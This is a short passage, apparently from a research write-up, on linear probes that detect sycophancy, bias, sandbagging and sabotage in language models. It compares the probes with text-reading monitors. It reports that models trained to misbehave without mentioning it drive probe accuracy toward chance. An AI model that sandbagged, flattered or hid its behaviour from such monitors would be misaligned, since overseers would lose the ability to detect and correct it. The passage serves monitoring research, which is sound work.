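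Text can also reveal bad behaviour more directly, for example when it includes instructions to behave badly or the model's own description of what it is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Removing the telltale text from the probes' input reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for bias probes was 0.58, compared with 0.74 when the telltale text was present. For sandbagging probes it was 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89.

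Some probes pick up information that monitors reading the text miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a sabotage probe with several language models that read the same steps of an agent's work. For every agent tested, the probe had a higher AUROC and higher recall at a 1% false-positive rate than every language model.

A small loss can also look more serious when compared with the text baseline. Suppose a text-only classifier has an AUROC of 0.84 on the labelled examples, and training lowers the AUROC of newly fitted probes from 0.88 to 0.85. That 0.03 drop removes three-quarters of the advantage gained by reading the activations.
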